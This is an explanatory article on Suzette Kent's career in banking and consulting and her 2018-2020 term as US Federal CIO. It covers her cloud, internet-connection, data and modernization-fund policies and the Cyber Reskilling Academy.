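# Suzette Kent: from banking and consulting to US Federal CIO

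## Banking, consulting and the 2018 appointment

Suzette Kent is an American executive who was the US government's Federal Chief Information Officer (Federal CIO) from February 2018 until July 2020. The Federal CIO heads the office that sets technology policy for federal agencies. Kent had previously worked in banking and consulting, mostly on payments, at the consulting firm Accenture, at a Dallas software and consulting company called Carreker, at J.P. Morgan, and at the accounting and consulting firm Ernst & Young (EY). Since leaving government she has run her own advisory firm and sat on the board of a regional bank, Hancock Whitney.

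### Payments and banking, 1990 to 2018

Kent earned a bachelor's degree in journalism from Louisiana State University in May 1990, according to the Baton Rouge television station WBRZ in *President Trump announces intent to appoint LSU alumna as federal CIO* (2018). The most direct record of her later jobs is her director biography in the proxy statement of the bank Hancock Whitney (2026), the document a listed company sends to shareholders before they vote. The bank gives months for J.P. Morgan and EY, but no dates for Accenture or Carreker.

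An older securities filing probably fills the gap. Carreker Corporation's *Form 10-K* (2006), the company's annual report to the US securities regulator, lists a Suzette L. Massie as an executive officer. She had been president of Global Payments Consulting since December 2004 and a partner in Accenture's financial services practice for the five years before that. The surname is different, but Kent's biographies give her the same presidency at Carreker and a partnership in the same Accenture practice, and the ages in the two filings fit one person. If Massie is Kent, as seems very likely, Kent was an Accenture partner from about the end of 1999 and moved to Carreker five years later. Neither filing covers the 1990s.

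Accenture advises large organizations on management and technology. Partners at such firms win projects from clients and are responsible for the results. Carreker Corporation described Kent's clients at Accenture as the 20 largest US banks. The projects are not public.

Carreker was a narrower business that sold banks software and advice for payments only. In early 2006 it had 495 employees, and its customers included all of the 20 largest US banks. Its consulting division had 23 people, compared with 284 in the division that made most of the software. The consultants helped banks plan for new regulation and technology, combine their payment operations after a merger, and clear checks faster and more cheaply.

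Check processing is an example of the work. A bank that accepts a check must collect the money from the check writer's bank, and for a long time that meant carrying the paper by truck or plane. The Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act, usually called Check 21, took effect in October 2004 and strongly encouraged banks to exchange images instead. The first bank scans the check and sends the image. If the other bank still wants paper, it gets a printed substitute, which the law treats like the original.

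Speed matters here because of "float", the gap between the day a bank credits its customer and the day it receives the money. At an interest rate of 4 percent, a bank that credited $100 million of checks every working day and collected one day later would incur a cost of about $11,000 a day, or some $2.7 million over 250 working days. Kent's division sold software for measuring and pricing float, and advised banks on the move to images.

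That line of work predated her time there. Under an earlier president of the division, Nancy Langer, Carreker announced a "Check 21 Readiness Program". In the announcement, carried by ATM Marketplace, a Harris Bank executive hoped to use the new law to make wider changes. By December 2004 the law had been in force for about two months. Kent's work would have come during the slower stage, when banks had to put image exchange to use.

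It is unclear when Kent left Carreker, which the payments processor CheckFree bought in 2007. *CheckFree Carreker Plan Includes Consulting Push*, in the trade newspaper American Banker, reported that CheckFree planned to expand the consulting business. Kent joined J.P. Morgan as a managing director in August 2008 and stayed for seven years.

Her first job there was in treasury services, the banking services that help companies collect, pay, move and hold cash. JPMorgan says its platform handles payment initiation, settlement and reconciliation. For example, a company with 200 shops might receive takings in local accounts all day. Overnight, the bank sweeps the balances into one central account, where the company's treasurer can see and use the cash. In the morning the company sends the bank a file of supplier payments (initiation). The bank moves the money (settlement) and returns a record,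 which the company's accounting software matches against its invoices (reconciliation). Software at the bank and the company handles every step, and a bank that changes a step must do so for many clients without losing a payment.

Kent was the division's global project management executive, so her teams ran the projects that built and changed such services, including cash management, trade, online banking and commercial cards. Kent wrote on her LinkedIn page, cited in Tamar Wilner's *Trump appoints his first federal CIO* (2018), that one of her roles at the bank covered hundreds of initiatives at more than 20 locations. She then moved to commercial banking as client solutions executive, with teams that supported sales, delivery and operations for the bank's business customers. Hancock Whitney does not say when she moved.

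In November 2015 Kent became a principal at EY. (US accounting firms use "principal" for partners who are not certified accountants.) She led teams that advised banks and capital markets firms on payments, technology, business processes, regulatory compliance, supply chain risk and new products.

Kent had spent years changing the systems that banks use to serve their customers, first as an adviser, then inside a bank, then as an adviser again. None of these jobs put her in charge of an organization's whole technology department, which a chief information officer normally runs. Critics of her appointment would point this out.

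BGS, a firm Kent joined in March 2022, says she had "over 29 years" in financial services before she became Federal CIO. But she graduated in May 1990 and entered government in February 2018, less than 28 years later, so that figure is too high unless she was already working in finance as a student. The "27-year career" in the Benton Institute's *President Trump Nominates Federal CIO* fits the dates better, although the same item wrongly calls EY a law firm.

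The other claim is that she "holds patents in banking processes". For now, this rests on the White House's announcement of her appointment, and WBRZ and BGS repeat the claim in the same words. None of them gives a patent number, title or year, so nobody can tell what she invented or with whom. No known patent record names her. One may exist under another surname, but Hancock Whitney's fairly detailed biography, written to show shareholders why she is qualified, doesn't mention patents.

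### What the Federal CIO can and cannot do

Congress created the job in the E-Government Act of 2002, which set up an Office of Electronic Government headed by an Administrator. The office sits inside the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees agencies' budgets and management. Administrator is still the legal title. The label "Federal CIO" came later, in 2009, according to a Nextgov report that i360Gov reposted as *Federal CIO Suzette Kent Tells Staff She's Retiring*.

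The president appoints the federal chief information officer (CIO) without a Senate vote. The CIO of the Department of Veterans Affairs must follow the technology policy that the federal CIO writes for civilian agencies, yet that post does require Senate confirmation, as the trade publication Nextgov pointed out in *Trump picks federal CIO* (2018).

The federal CIO's powers are mostly to write rules and oversee agencies. According to Wilner, they cover planning and control of technology investments, the overall design of agencies' systems, information security, privacy, public access to information, and access for people with disabilities. In her *Testimony to House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (July 2018), Kent described her role as helping OMB's director, then Mick Mulvaney, carry out duties that the law assigns to OMB. Some of these duties come from the E-Government Act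 and others from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which governs how agencies protect their systems. Her office wrote security policy for civilian agencies and collected data on how well they followed it. It checked compliance together with the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards laboratory.

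The Federal CIO's power has considerable limits. The legal authority belongs to OMB, and the Federal CIO uses it on the director's behalf. Under FISMA, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence oversee the security of national security systems. Each agency runs its own systems under its own chief information officer. The Federal CIO can issue a policy, track which agencies are behind on it and raise the matter when OMB reviews budgets, but cannot replace an agency's old computers.

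The Federal CIO therefore relies heavily on persuasion, mainly through the CIO Council, where the agencies' chief information officers work together under the Federal CIO's lead and compare how they design, buy and run technology. Emergencies also take up time. According to Nextgov, Kent's predecessors dealt with the failed launch of the HealthCare.gov insurance website and the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management, after which they pressed agencies to adopt two-factor login.

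### A year under an acting CIO

Tony Scott, the last Federal CIO of the Obama administration, left on January 17, 2017, according to the trade magazine FedTech in *Suzette Kent New Federal CIO* (2018). His deputy, Margie Graves, a former deputy CIO at Homeland Security, was acting CIO for the next thirteen months. The gap before Scott's appointment had lasted only a few months, going by the dates in Wikipedia's *Federal Chief Information Officer of the United States*. When the White House announced Kent, acting officials also held the CIO posts at Defense, State, Treasury, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services, Nextgov reported. The Benton Institute noted that the government had no chief information security officer.

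Some people took the delay as a sign of indifference. One former CIO told FCW (2018), a magazine on federal technology, that the administration had cared far more about hiring for its Office of American Innovation, a White House team, than about finding a Federal CIO. Matt Lira, a White House adviser on innovation, disagreed, telling the magazine in January 2018 that White House officials were "strong believers" in the office of the Federal CIO. He later pointed to an executive order of May 15, 2018 that strengthened the position of agency CIOs. The order is fair evidence of the administration's attitude by then, but it does not explain why the post had been empty for a year.

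Work continued without a permanent CIO. In December 2017, before Kent's appointment was announced, the White House published its *Report to the President on Federal IT Modernization*, which set out 52 tasks, each with a deadline. Kent spent her first months carrying out this plan, and in her testimony she called herself fortunate to have started with "a clear, focused agenda".

### The announcement and its reception

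On January 26, 2018, the White House announced that President Trump intended to appoint Kent. Several outlets wrote that he had "nominated" her, which suggests a Senate vote that the post does not require. The White House described her as a leader of large business transformations and put unusual emphasis on people, claiming that "retooling the workforce" had been essential in her projects. According to GovLoop's *Trump Taps Financial Services Expert as Federal CIO*, the White House did not specify what she would work on first.

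GovLoop also called her the fourth person and the first woman to hold the role permanently. Both statements are true if only people with the title "Federal CIO" are counted. The Obama administration counted the same way when it announced Scott. The White House's *Next US Chief Information Officer* (2015) lists Vivek Kundra and Steven VanRoekel as the nation's first CIOs. But the office existed before the title, and a woman, Karen Evans, had already led it as Administrator for most of George W. Bush's presidency.

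The appointment surprised people in federal technology because Kent had never worked in government, according to FCW. Jessie Bur of *Federal Times* went through Kent's LinkedIn profile and found that she had never been a chief information officer.

Unlike Scott, VanRoekel, Kundra and Evans, Kent had neither run a large organization's technology nor worked in government before taking over the office. Scott also had no background in federal government, but he had been CIO of the Walt Disney Company from 2005 to 2008 and of Microsoft from 2008 to 2013, and had then led information technology at the software company VMware. VanRoekel had held a senior post at the Federal Communications Commission after a long career at Microsoft. Kundra had been chief technology officer of the District of Columbia, and Evans had been CIO of the Department of Energy.

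A CIO learns things that a consultant may see only from outside, such as how to keep an old system running for another year on a fixed budget. Kent also had to learn the rules of federal budgeting and purchasing on the job. But the Federal CIO's work is largely to get many separate organizations to make the same change at about the same time, rather than to run their systems, and Kent had done similar work at J.P. Morgan. In her testimony, she told the committee that cybersecurity and data protection are central to finance and that she brought the same high expectations to government. Her résumé made her a plausible choice for a coordinating job and a riskier one for anything that depended on knowing how agencies work. Graves reduced part of that risk by staying on as deputy.

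### When she started

Sources disagree about Kent's first day. Some biographies give January 29, 2018, the Monday after the announcement, and the Nextgov report that i360Gov reposted also has her joining the government in January. But on July 25, 2018, Kent told the House committee, "Tomorrow will mark five months serving as the Federal Chief Information Officer", which would put her first day on Monday, February 26.

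February 26 is the more reliable start date, and the other evidence is consistent with it. CIO Dive reported when the appointment was announced that the White House had not released a start date. On February 7, Wilner still referred to "plans to appoint" her. According to Hancock Whitney, she left EY and entered government in February. The January 29 date probably comes from news coverage of the announcement.

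The four weeks affect who was responsible for some of the modernization plan's deadlines. The plan called for a task force on cloud email by the end of January, so that deadline fell to Graves. Kent's first deadlines came soon after she arrived. In March she had to produce a preliminary update of the policy on how agency networks connect to the internet, and by April 1 she had to revise the government's cybersecurity goal.

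## Policy work as Federal CIO, 2018 to 2020

Kent's office updated more than half a dozen of the government's main technology policies in two and a half years, according to Nextgov. As Federal CIO, she is known mostly for a new cloud strategy, a new policy on how agencies connect to the internet, the first government-wide data strategy, and a fund for replacing old systems. Much of this work was already under way when she arrived.

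### The agenda Kent inherited

The December 2017 modernization report had promised new policies on cloud services and internet connections. That month Congress also passed the Modernizing Government Technology Act, which created the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF). The President's Management Agenda, which set out the administration's management goals for the federal government, then made IT modernization a priority and put the Federal CIO in charge of it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and property for other agencies, had set up "Centers of Excellence" to help agencies modernize, starting with the Department of Agriculture. Kent described these efforts in a May 2018 post, *EO 13800 and Updates on Federal IT Modernization Efforts*.

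In her July 2018 testimony on cybersecurity, Kent said that OMB and its partner agencies had completed 37 of the report's 52 tasks, many ahead of schedule, and intended to finish the rest by the end of the year. Some of the deadlines fell before she took office, so the total reflects a shared effort.

She also reported weaknesses that OMB and the Department of Homeland Security had found when they assessed cybersecurity risk management at 97 agencies. Agencies lacked awareness of the threats they faced, the means to detect intruders or stolen data leaving their networks, and clear accountability for fixing problems. Federal cybersecurity spending was $15 billion, and Kent said OMB was using the findings to get more protection for that money.

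### From Cloud First to Cloud Smart

Cloud computing means using shared computing power, storage or software over a network and paying for what one uses. The government's first cloud policy, Cloud First, required agencies to evaluate cloud options from 2011. According to the Department of the Interior's *Cloud Smart Strategy*, it directed agencies to move to the cloud but gave no specific guidance on how.

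Cloud First did not help agencies decide whether to rewrite old applications before moving them to the cloud, which left room for expensive mistakes. An agency could copy an application unchanged onto a provider's servers and keep all its inefficiencies. Rewriting it first would cost more at the start but might be cheaper over ten years.

OMB released a draft of the replacement, Cloud Smart, in September 2018. The final version appeared under Kent's name on June 24, 2019, as the *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy*. It told agencies to choose whatever environment best served their mission, "cloud or otherwise", and gave advice on security, procurement and workforce skills. For example, it said an agency's contract with a cloud provider should guarantee continuous access to logs showing who has used the agency's data.

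The strategy also required every agency to review its applications. An agency with three programs for requesting leave might find two redundant and shut them down before deciding whether to move the third to the cloud.

One obstacle was the government's own approval process. The FedRAMP program checks the security of cloud services so that agencies can share the results, but many agencies repeated checks that others had already done. Kent's strategy acknowledged the duplication and promised work on it. Nextgov's *OMB finalizes "Cloud Smart"* (2019) found that the final text added little to the draft.

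Two days after releasing it, Kent testified at a House hearing on the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014 (FITARA), which gave agency CIOs more authority over technology spending. Congress uses a scorecard to track agencies' progress under the law. She said in *Testimony of Federal Chief Information Officer Suzette Kent* (2019) that the share of federal email in commercial clouds had risen from 45 to 72 percent, or nearly 1.8 million mailboxes. Agencies had closed or consolidated 150 data centers.

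The email figure runs only to March 2019, before the final strategy came out, so that strategy cannot explain it. The draft may have helped, but agencies had been moving email to the cloud for years, and the 2017 report already included tasks on cloud email. Kent's figures show that agencies were adopting the cloud during her term, but not how much her policy sped this up.

On security, she said that all 23 large civilian agencies had met the administration's targets for detecting data theft, and that 21 had met its targets for mobile devices. That looks like progress on a weakness she had reported a year earlier, although the administration was measuring itself against its own targets. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in March 2019 that the government had made progress in managing its technology purchases and operations, but that significant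 work remained.

### Trusted Internet Connections: a worked example

OMB announced the Trusted Internet Connections (TIC) policy in November 2007. Agencies had many separate links to the outside world and protected them in different ways. The policy made agencies send outside traffic through a limited number of physical access points, where a Homeland Security system called EINSTEIN could watch for intrusions.

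Suppose an employee in an agency's Denver office wants to open a document stored by a cloud provider, also in Denver. The agency's access point is near Washington. Under the old policy, the connection works like this:

1. The employee's laptop sends a request across the agency's network to the access point, about 1,500 miles away.
2. Security equipment there inspects the request, and EINSTEIN monitors the traffic.
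3. The request travels back across the country to the provider in Denver.
4. The document returns by the same route.

The detour adds about 6,000 miles to each request and reply. Light travels through optical fiber at about 125,000 miles a second, so the extra delay is at least 0.05 seconds. One such delay is hard to notice, but they can add up because a program may exchange dozens of messages to open one file. All the agency's cloud traffic also competes for capacity at the access point. An employee at home would typically connect to the agency's network first, through an encrypted link called a virtual private network (VPN), and their traffic would then follow the same path.

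The new policy removed the need for the detour in some situations. Margaret Weichert, OMB's deputy director for management, rescinded four older memoranda in *Update to the Trusted Internet Connections (TIC) Initiative* (2019). She also told Homeland Security to write "use cases" describing when traffic could bypass the access point and what protections an agency needed instead. The first list covered cloud services, branch offices and remote workers using government equipment.

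With an approved use case, the laptop in Denver can connect directly to the provider. The agency now has to protect both ends of the connection, for instance by confirming who the user is, checking that the laptop has current security updates, and encrypting the document. It must still meet federal requirements for detecting intrusions, and its CIO must keep an inventory of its network connections in case Homeland Security needs it during an attack.

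The employee would not have noticed any change on September 12, 2019, the day Weichert signed the memo. The old route remained the default for any situation without a use case. Homeland Security had 60 days to set out a process for running pilots and approving use cases. Agencies had a year to update their own rules, a deadline that fell about two months after Kent left.

The rewrite took about 21 months from the December 2017 report. The first pilots, chosen from more than 20 proposals, began in March 2018 and were supposed to produce data within 90 days. OMB released a draft for public comment in December 2018. The final policy kept most of the draft, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. Kent's office oversaw the rewrite, but the 2017 report had required it, and Homeland Security had to work out much of the technical detail.

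### The Federal Data Strategy

Before 2019 the government had no comprehensive strategy for its data. Agencies collected and labeled information for their own purposes, which made it hard to combine. If one agency lists a company by its tax number and another by its trade name, someone has to match the records to see what the company receives from both.

The Federal Data Strategy, released in June 2019, set out ten principles and 40 practices for managing and using data. Yearly action plans were to turn these into tasks. The first plan, for 2020, had 20 actions. For example, agencies had to set up a data governance body and assess their employees' data skills.

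In a law that President Trump signed in January 2019, Congress required a chief data officer at each agency and a Chief Data Officer Council. Kent's office helped carry out the law. Nextgov's *Federal CIO Kent to exit in July* gives her too much credit when it lists the council's creation among the initiatives she spearheaded.

The administration's best example of results came from the pandemic. According to *PMA Tech Initiatives Support Rapid Response to COVID-19*, a post on the government's performance website, the Department of Health and Human Services built a system in nine days that combined more than 200 datasets on the virus. The post credits the data strategy with helping agencies share data. The strategy may have helped, but the first action plan was only a few months old, and agencies have a strong reason to share data in an emergency anyway.

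### The Technology Modernization Fund

The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) addressed a budget problem. The government was spending over $90 billion a year on technology, and about three-quarters of it went to running existing systems. An agency that wanted to replace an old system had to find the money while still paying to operate it.

The fund worked like a lender. An agency submitted a short proposal and, if the fund's board liked it, a full plan with milestones and estimated savings. Approved projects received money in installments as they met their milestones. Agencies then had five years to repay it with a small fee, whether or not the project saved anything. For instance, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) won $20 million to move five critical systems off an old mainframe. With the 3 percent fee, it would have owed $20.6 million, or about $4.1 million a year.

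Kent chaired the seven-member board, which made its first awards in June 2018. A GSA office administered the fund. OMB issued its first instructions to applicants on February 27, 2018, probably one day after Kent started, so she did not create the fund's basic design.

GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2019) reported that the board had awarded about $89 million to seven projects by the end of August 2019, and that none had yet saved money. GAO judged all seven savings estimates unreliable. None of the projects had analyzed how risks might affect its costs, and the fund's cost template came without written instructions. The program office had committed about $1.2 million to running the fund but had collected $33,165 in fees, or 3 percent of that amount.

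Two projects had also shrunk. The Department of Energy had cut the number of mailboxes it planned to move to the cloud from about 47,000 to 23,000. Agriculture had received approval to move ten applications but now intended to move one.

OMB objected. In a reply quoted in Nextgov's *GAO frets about TMF payback, fees* (2019), Weichert said the program office had two people and needed less than $1 million a year. She also argued, reasonably, that the fund needed much more money. The administration had requested $438 million over two years and Congress had provided $125 million, and a small fund makes fewer loans and collects fewer fees. But lack of money doesn't excuse the bad estimates, because OMB and GSA could have improved them with clearer instructions. The problem continued after Kent's term, when GAO found that 10 of the 11 projects it reviewed through August 2021 lacked reliable cost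 estimates.

Results are now available for some of the early projects. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) compares expected and actual savings for six completed projects. The board made five of those awards while Kent was chair:

| Project | Original award | Final investment | Expected savings | Savings by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUD: mainframe systems to the cloud | $20.0m | $13.9m | $48.2m | None |
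| Labor: digital visa certification | $3.5m | $3.5m | $6.5m | $1.6m |
| GSA: application modernization | $15.0m | $7.3m | $1.3m | $0.6m |
| Agriculture: applications to the cloud | $5.0m | $0.2m | $0.9m | $0.6m |
| Agriculture: specialty crops system | $8.0m | $8.0m | $5.2m | $3.6m |

Only the Labor project is on track. HUD moved off its mainframe, but higher costs for the move and the new cloud systems used up the savings. Together, the five projects cost about $33 million and had saved about $6.3 million. The projects also had aims besides savings, since a newer system may be safer or easier to use. GSA objects that GAO leaves out costs that agencies avoided. Kent told Congress in June 2019 that TMF projects had produced "working strategies that can be easily replicated", which seems too optimistic given the figures in the table, at least about money.

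### The pandemic memorandum

On March 22, 2020, OMB directed agencies to use technology as much as they could to keep working during the COVID-19 emergency. Weichert signed the memorandum, M-20-19, *Harnessing Technology to Support Mission Continuity*, which consists mostly of nine questions and answers for technology staff.

Much of the advice was practical. Agencies should buy more licenses for collaboration tools, replace paper forms with digital ones, and accept electronic signatures. They should install the latest security updates on VPNs and keep government files off personal devices. If an agency could not take the fingerprints new employees normally need for an identity card, it could issue a different credential, record it, and provide the proper card later. Help desks should prepare for more calls and confirm each caller's identity, because an attacker might pose as an employee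 who had lost access.

The memo mainly clarified for cautious agencies what they were already allowed to do, and created few new powers. It directed further questions to Kent's office. The clarification was useful because, according to the memo, some agencies had modern tools but still followed procedures that made little use of them.

The administration reported that several agencies, including GSA, HUD and the Environmental Protection Agency, soon had over 95 percent of staff teleworking. The Department of Education reworked its login system, laptop distribution and VPN capacity in five days. The attention to VPNs suggests that, six months after the new TIC policy, many remote workers still used the older route through agency networks.

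The speed of the pandemic response impressed Kent. In *Public Service Recognition Week* (2020), she compared large private-sector projects to a sprint and government ones to "an obstacle course within a marathon". In a company, she wrote, the chief executive sets the goal and provides the resources, while in government several organizations have a say over resources, and purchasing has many steps and rules. She thought the pandemic had proved that government could sometimes move quickly too. Her own TIC policy followed the slower route, with pilots, public comments and a year-long deadline.

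### Colleagues and a critic

When Kent announced her departure in June 2020, Federal News Network asked ten people who had worked closely with her to assess her impact. Nearly all praised her. Trey Hodgkins, a consultant and former policy head of a technology trade group, thought her updated policies would guide agencies long after she left. Mike Hettinger, a consultant and former House staff member, liked that Cloud Smart let agencies choose the type of cloud that suited them. John Zangardi, a former CIO of Homeland Security, said she had helped his department cut data center costs and move to the cloud sooner.

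These people were not neutral, since several had worked with Kent in government and many now worked for vendors or groups that represented them. Bill Marion, who praised the data strategy, was at Accenture, her former employer. People in such jobs have little reason to criticize a departing official in public. Matt Cornelius, an OMB adviser during her term, claimed that every critical program she oversaw had "moved in a dramatically positive direction". GAO's findings on the TMF, published six months earlier, contradict that claim.

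John Weiler, who ran the IT Acquisition Advisory Council, was the exception. He counted Cloud Smart among her successes but said that her office "spent more time talking than doing". Without giving specific examples, he blamed her for not correcting flawed approaches to tracking technology costs and developing software, and for letting entrenched interests block changes that Congress had ordered.

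Weiler's charge is unfair to the policy work. Writing rules is a large part of the office's job, and Kent's office updated several that had been out of date for years. In July 2018 she promised Congress new policies on data centers, network connections and the government's most sensitive systems, and all three were out by September 2019. Persuading agencies to follow these policies also involves a lot of talking.

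The Trusted Internet Connections (TIC) changes had barely reached agencies when Kent left, and the early Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) projects mostly missed their savings targets. Agencies and Congress share the blame for that, but Kent chaired the board that approved the projects on weak estimates.

### What still stands in 2026

The TIC update remains in force. *Trusted Internet Connections (TIC)*, the program page of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, cites the 2019 memo as the program's basis. The CIO Council's website still presents Cloud Smart as the federal cloud strategy, but the page is undated. It is less clear whether OMB still uses the Federal Data Strategy. M-20-19 responded to the COVID-19 national emergency, which ended in 2023.

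However, a policy's survival is weak evidence that it is good. Cloud First lasted eight years and the original TIC policy nearly twelve, though both had become obstacles by the time Kent's office replaced them.

The TMF has changed the most. Congress added $1 billion in 2021, and GSA stopped charging the fees that GAO had criticized. GSA later let agencies repay as little as half of what they received, then returned to favoring full repayment in 2025. The fund's authorization lapsed in December 2025, which stopped new investments until Congress renewed it. A stopgap law signed in September 2026 extended it again, but only to December 11, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026). The fund was still investing that fall. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reported four new investments worth $83 million at the departments of State, Agriculture and Transportation.

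## Artificial intelligence and staff retraining

Kent spoke often about artificial intelligence (AI) while in office, mostly to urge agencies to try it and to prepare their data and staff for it. Her best-known retraining effort was the Cyber Reskilling Academy, a 2019 pilot that trained federal employees in cyber defense. Its students did well on their tests, but few moved into cyber jobs.

### Kent's case for AI in 2019

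These speeches came more than three years before ChatGPT. At the time, AI in government mostly meant software that made predictions or sorted images. For example, the Defense Department was testing an algorithm that predicted when H-60 helicopters would need maintenance, according to Federal News Network's *Reskilling academy opens up new round of applications*.

Kent discussed AI most fully on March 27, 2019, at an AI conference run by AFCEA, an association for people in military and government technology. GovCIO Media's *Leaders Tackle the Current Federal State of AI* reports that she wanted agencies to act because one agency's success would spread to others. She favored pilots, which let an agency learn from a small trial before it commits much money. *White House previews next steps for AI and data policy* (Flood, 2019) quotes her as saying that agencies that ran pilots would advance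 "much more quickly".

Kent thought data would need more investment than policy or cooperation between agencies. At a Washington conference held by the chipmaker NVIDIA, she compared AI without good data to the world's fastest plane with no fuel. A program that predicts helicopter failures, for example, has to learn from old repair records. If one base records a worn part by its number and another writes only "replaced", the program may not recognize the same fault. The Federal Data Strategy, which came out about ten weeks after the AFCEA speech, was therefore part of her plan for AI.

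At the AI World Government conference in June, Kent said that AI could do manual tasks faster and with fewer errors while also creating new positions (Rivers, 2019, *Suzette Kent*). In July, at an event held by IBM and the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, she said the administration wanted to go "beyond the technical" and retrain "a broader swath of employees", ExecutiveGov reported.

Kent doesn't seem to have said how many jobs would be lost or created, or when. OMB estimated that 400,000 people, nearly 20 percent of the federal workforce, would need retraining, according to Federal Times' *What makes federal reskilling programs flourish or fail* (2020).

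### Who made AI policy

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the administration's work on AI research. An executive order of February 2019 made a Select Committee on AI, which worked under that office, responsible for coordinating the government's AI effort. The Pentagon had its own AI center.

Kent's office dealt with how civilian agencies used technology and managed data. MeriTalk reported that she told the AFCEA audience her office was drafting a policy on automated technology, which would cover cybersecurity, privacy, ethics, and oversight of models and data. No such policy seems to have come out before she left. The nearest equivalent was an executive order directing agencies to list their uses of AI, which President Trump signed in December 2020, five months after her departure. By 2023, 21 agencies were submitting such lists, according to Brookings' *Assessing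 the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

Her influence on federal AI was mostly indirect. She worked on what AI needs, such as cloud services, usable data and trained staff, and used her speeches to urge agencies to adopt it.

### Why staff found RPA easier to accept

Officials often discussed AI together with robotic process automation (RPA), although the two work differently. RPA software follows rules that a person has written. To process invoices, a bot might open each email, copy the supplier's name and the amount into the payment system, and send anything over $10,000 to a manager. If a supplier moves the amount to another part of the invoice, the bot may stop or copy the wrong number.

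A machine learning program can learn to detect fraudulent invoices without anyone writing a rule. It analyzes thousands of old invoices that staff have labeled as valid or fraudulent, finds patterns that separate the two groups, and uses them to estimate how likely a new invoice is to be fraudulent. It can handle invoices that differ from the old ones, but employees may be unable to tell why it flagged a particular invoice.

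RPA probably met less resistance because it took over work that people disliked and left the judgment to them. In the fall of 2019, Veronica Villalobos of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, said that RPA pilots had freed employees from their most repetitive tasks. People who had been bored were now "excited to come to work again", as reported in Federal News Network's *OPM to launch job rotation program for cyber reskilling academy graduates*. Tennessee later made a similar appeal to state employees with a video of bots taking over paper-based chores, according to Route Fifty's *Agencies Opting for Bots See More Efficiency—And Resistance* (2023).

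That evidence comes from managers who were promoting the software. At the same 2019 event, an Agriculture Department official described "trepidation" as well as excitement among staff. FedScoop has since reported that federal leaders still encounter hesitancy about AI, and that some respond by first using it for tasks no one wants to do, the same approach that won people over to RPA.

### The Cyber Reskilling Academy

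The government announced the academy on November 30, 2018. The CIO Council's *Reskilling Academy* (2018) included statements from Kent and Education Secretary Betsy DeVos. The council's workforce committee ran the academy with the Department of Education. Agencies had many unfilled cyber jobs, and Kent argued that current employees were a good source of candidates. She said in Nextgov's *Federal CIO* (2019) that these employees already had security clearances and knew the government's work, so agencies could skip outside recruiting.

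The first cohort, for people who did not work in IT, had 25 places. Kent's deputy, Margie Graves, expected perhaps a couple of hundred applicants, but 1,517 people applied, she said in GovCIO Media's *First Cybersecurity Reskilling Cohort Graduates*. The CIO Council then found money for five more students, who would attend online. This explains why some sources give 25 places and others 30, although GovCIO Media still counted 25 graduates in July. GovLoop reported 24 students in person and six online.

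According to McDaniel (2019) in *CIO Suzette Kent*, Kent took the applications as a sign that federal employees were interested in the administration's push for AI and automation. She read too much into them, because the applicants wanted free training in a fast-growing field, and that is weak evidence of how they would feel if software took over part of their own work.

The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, screened the applicants with an aptitude test and taught the class for about three months, until July 14, 2019. Students learned how networks operate, did some coding and practiced defending systems. They took two professional certification exams. On the first attempt, 97 percent passed the one in general security and 91 percent passed the one in handling attacks. GovLoop reported that the average scores, 88 and 82 percent, were above the industry standard.

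The second cohort ran from July 8 to September 20. Some outlets described its students as IT professionals, but the CIO Council had opened it to all federal employees. The contractor, this time Comtech Telecommunications, gave applicants basic science and math problems and asked about their attitudes, such as how well they tolerated repetitive tasks. The students took a practical test every week. In one type of exercise, a hacker had broken into a system, and the student had to work out when and how.

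FedScoop's *As the Cyber Reskilling Academy's second cohort moves on, trainers reflect* reports Comtech's results. Of the 20 students, 19 finished, and 16 of those moved up to a higher skill tier. Agencies soon selected 20 percent of the graduates, or about four people, for cyber positions.

| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,517 | 600 |
| Places | 30 (25 planned) | 20 |
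| Admission rate | 2.0% (1.6% for 25 places) | 3.3% |
| Main result | 97% and 91% passed the two exams at the first attempt | 16 of 19 finishers rose a skill tier |
| Reported moves to cyber jobs | None by January 2020 | About 4 |

The applicant counts for the two cohorts add up to 2,117, but an OMB official later told Federal Times that more than 2,300 people had applied. By either count, about one applicant in 45 got in.

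The test results are good evidence that talented beginners can learn the basics of cyber defense in a few months, but weak evidence about other employees, because the organizers picked a small group they expected to do well. The contractors also had a stake in the outcome. The body that certified the first cohort is affiliated with SANS, and Comtech measured the second cohort with its own product, which it was selling to other agencies.

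### Why a cyber job could mean a pay cut

In March 2019, before the first class began, Kent told reporters that agencies were already asking for one, two or three graduates each. By the following January nobody from the first cohort had changed jobs, according to Government Executive's *Merit Board Offers Advice to Fix Reskilling Program* (2020). The main obstacle was the General Schedule, the federal pay scale, which runs from GS-1 to GS-15:

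1. Agencies assign a grade to each job according to its duties and the qualifications it requires. The pay goes with the job, whatever else the person in it can do.
2. The students in the first cohort already held fairly senior positions, at GS-12 to GS-15, in fields such as purchasing and privacy.
3. To move into a cyber job at the same grade, an employee normally needs at least 52 weeks of relevant experience at the level below. A three-month course could not provide that.
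4. The graduates therefore qualified mainly for entry-level cyber defense jobs, which agencies often place at lower grades.
5. Anyone who took such a job would usually earn less. The law gives temporary pay protection to employees who move down because their agency is cutting positions, but not to volunteers.

Francisco Salguero, the Agriculture Department's deputy CIO, gave the example of a GS-14 employee whose training leads to a job at GS-12 or GS-13. In the Washington area in 2019, GS-12 salaries ranged from about $83,000 to about $108,000, while GS-14 salaries started at about $117,000.

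Mary Gabriel, a graduate who worked on purchasing for the Coast Guard, didn't think she could get a cyber defense job at her grade. "If there is I haven't found it," she said in Nextgov's *Cyber reskilling grads grow skills*. The course still helped her ask better questions about the security requirements for new ships. Shannon Riley, who handled privacy at the Department of Education, said she could use what she had learned every week. Riley also pointed out that most federal cyber jobs were in Washington, so graduates from elsewhere might have to move.

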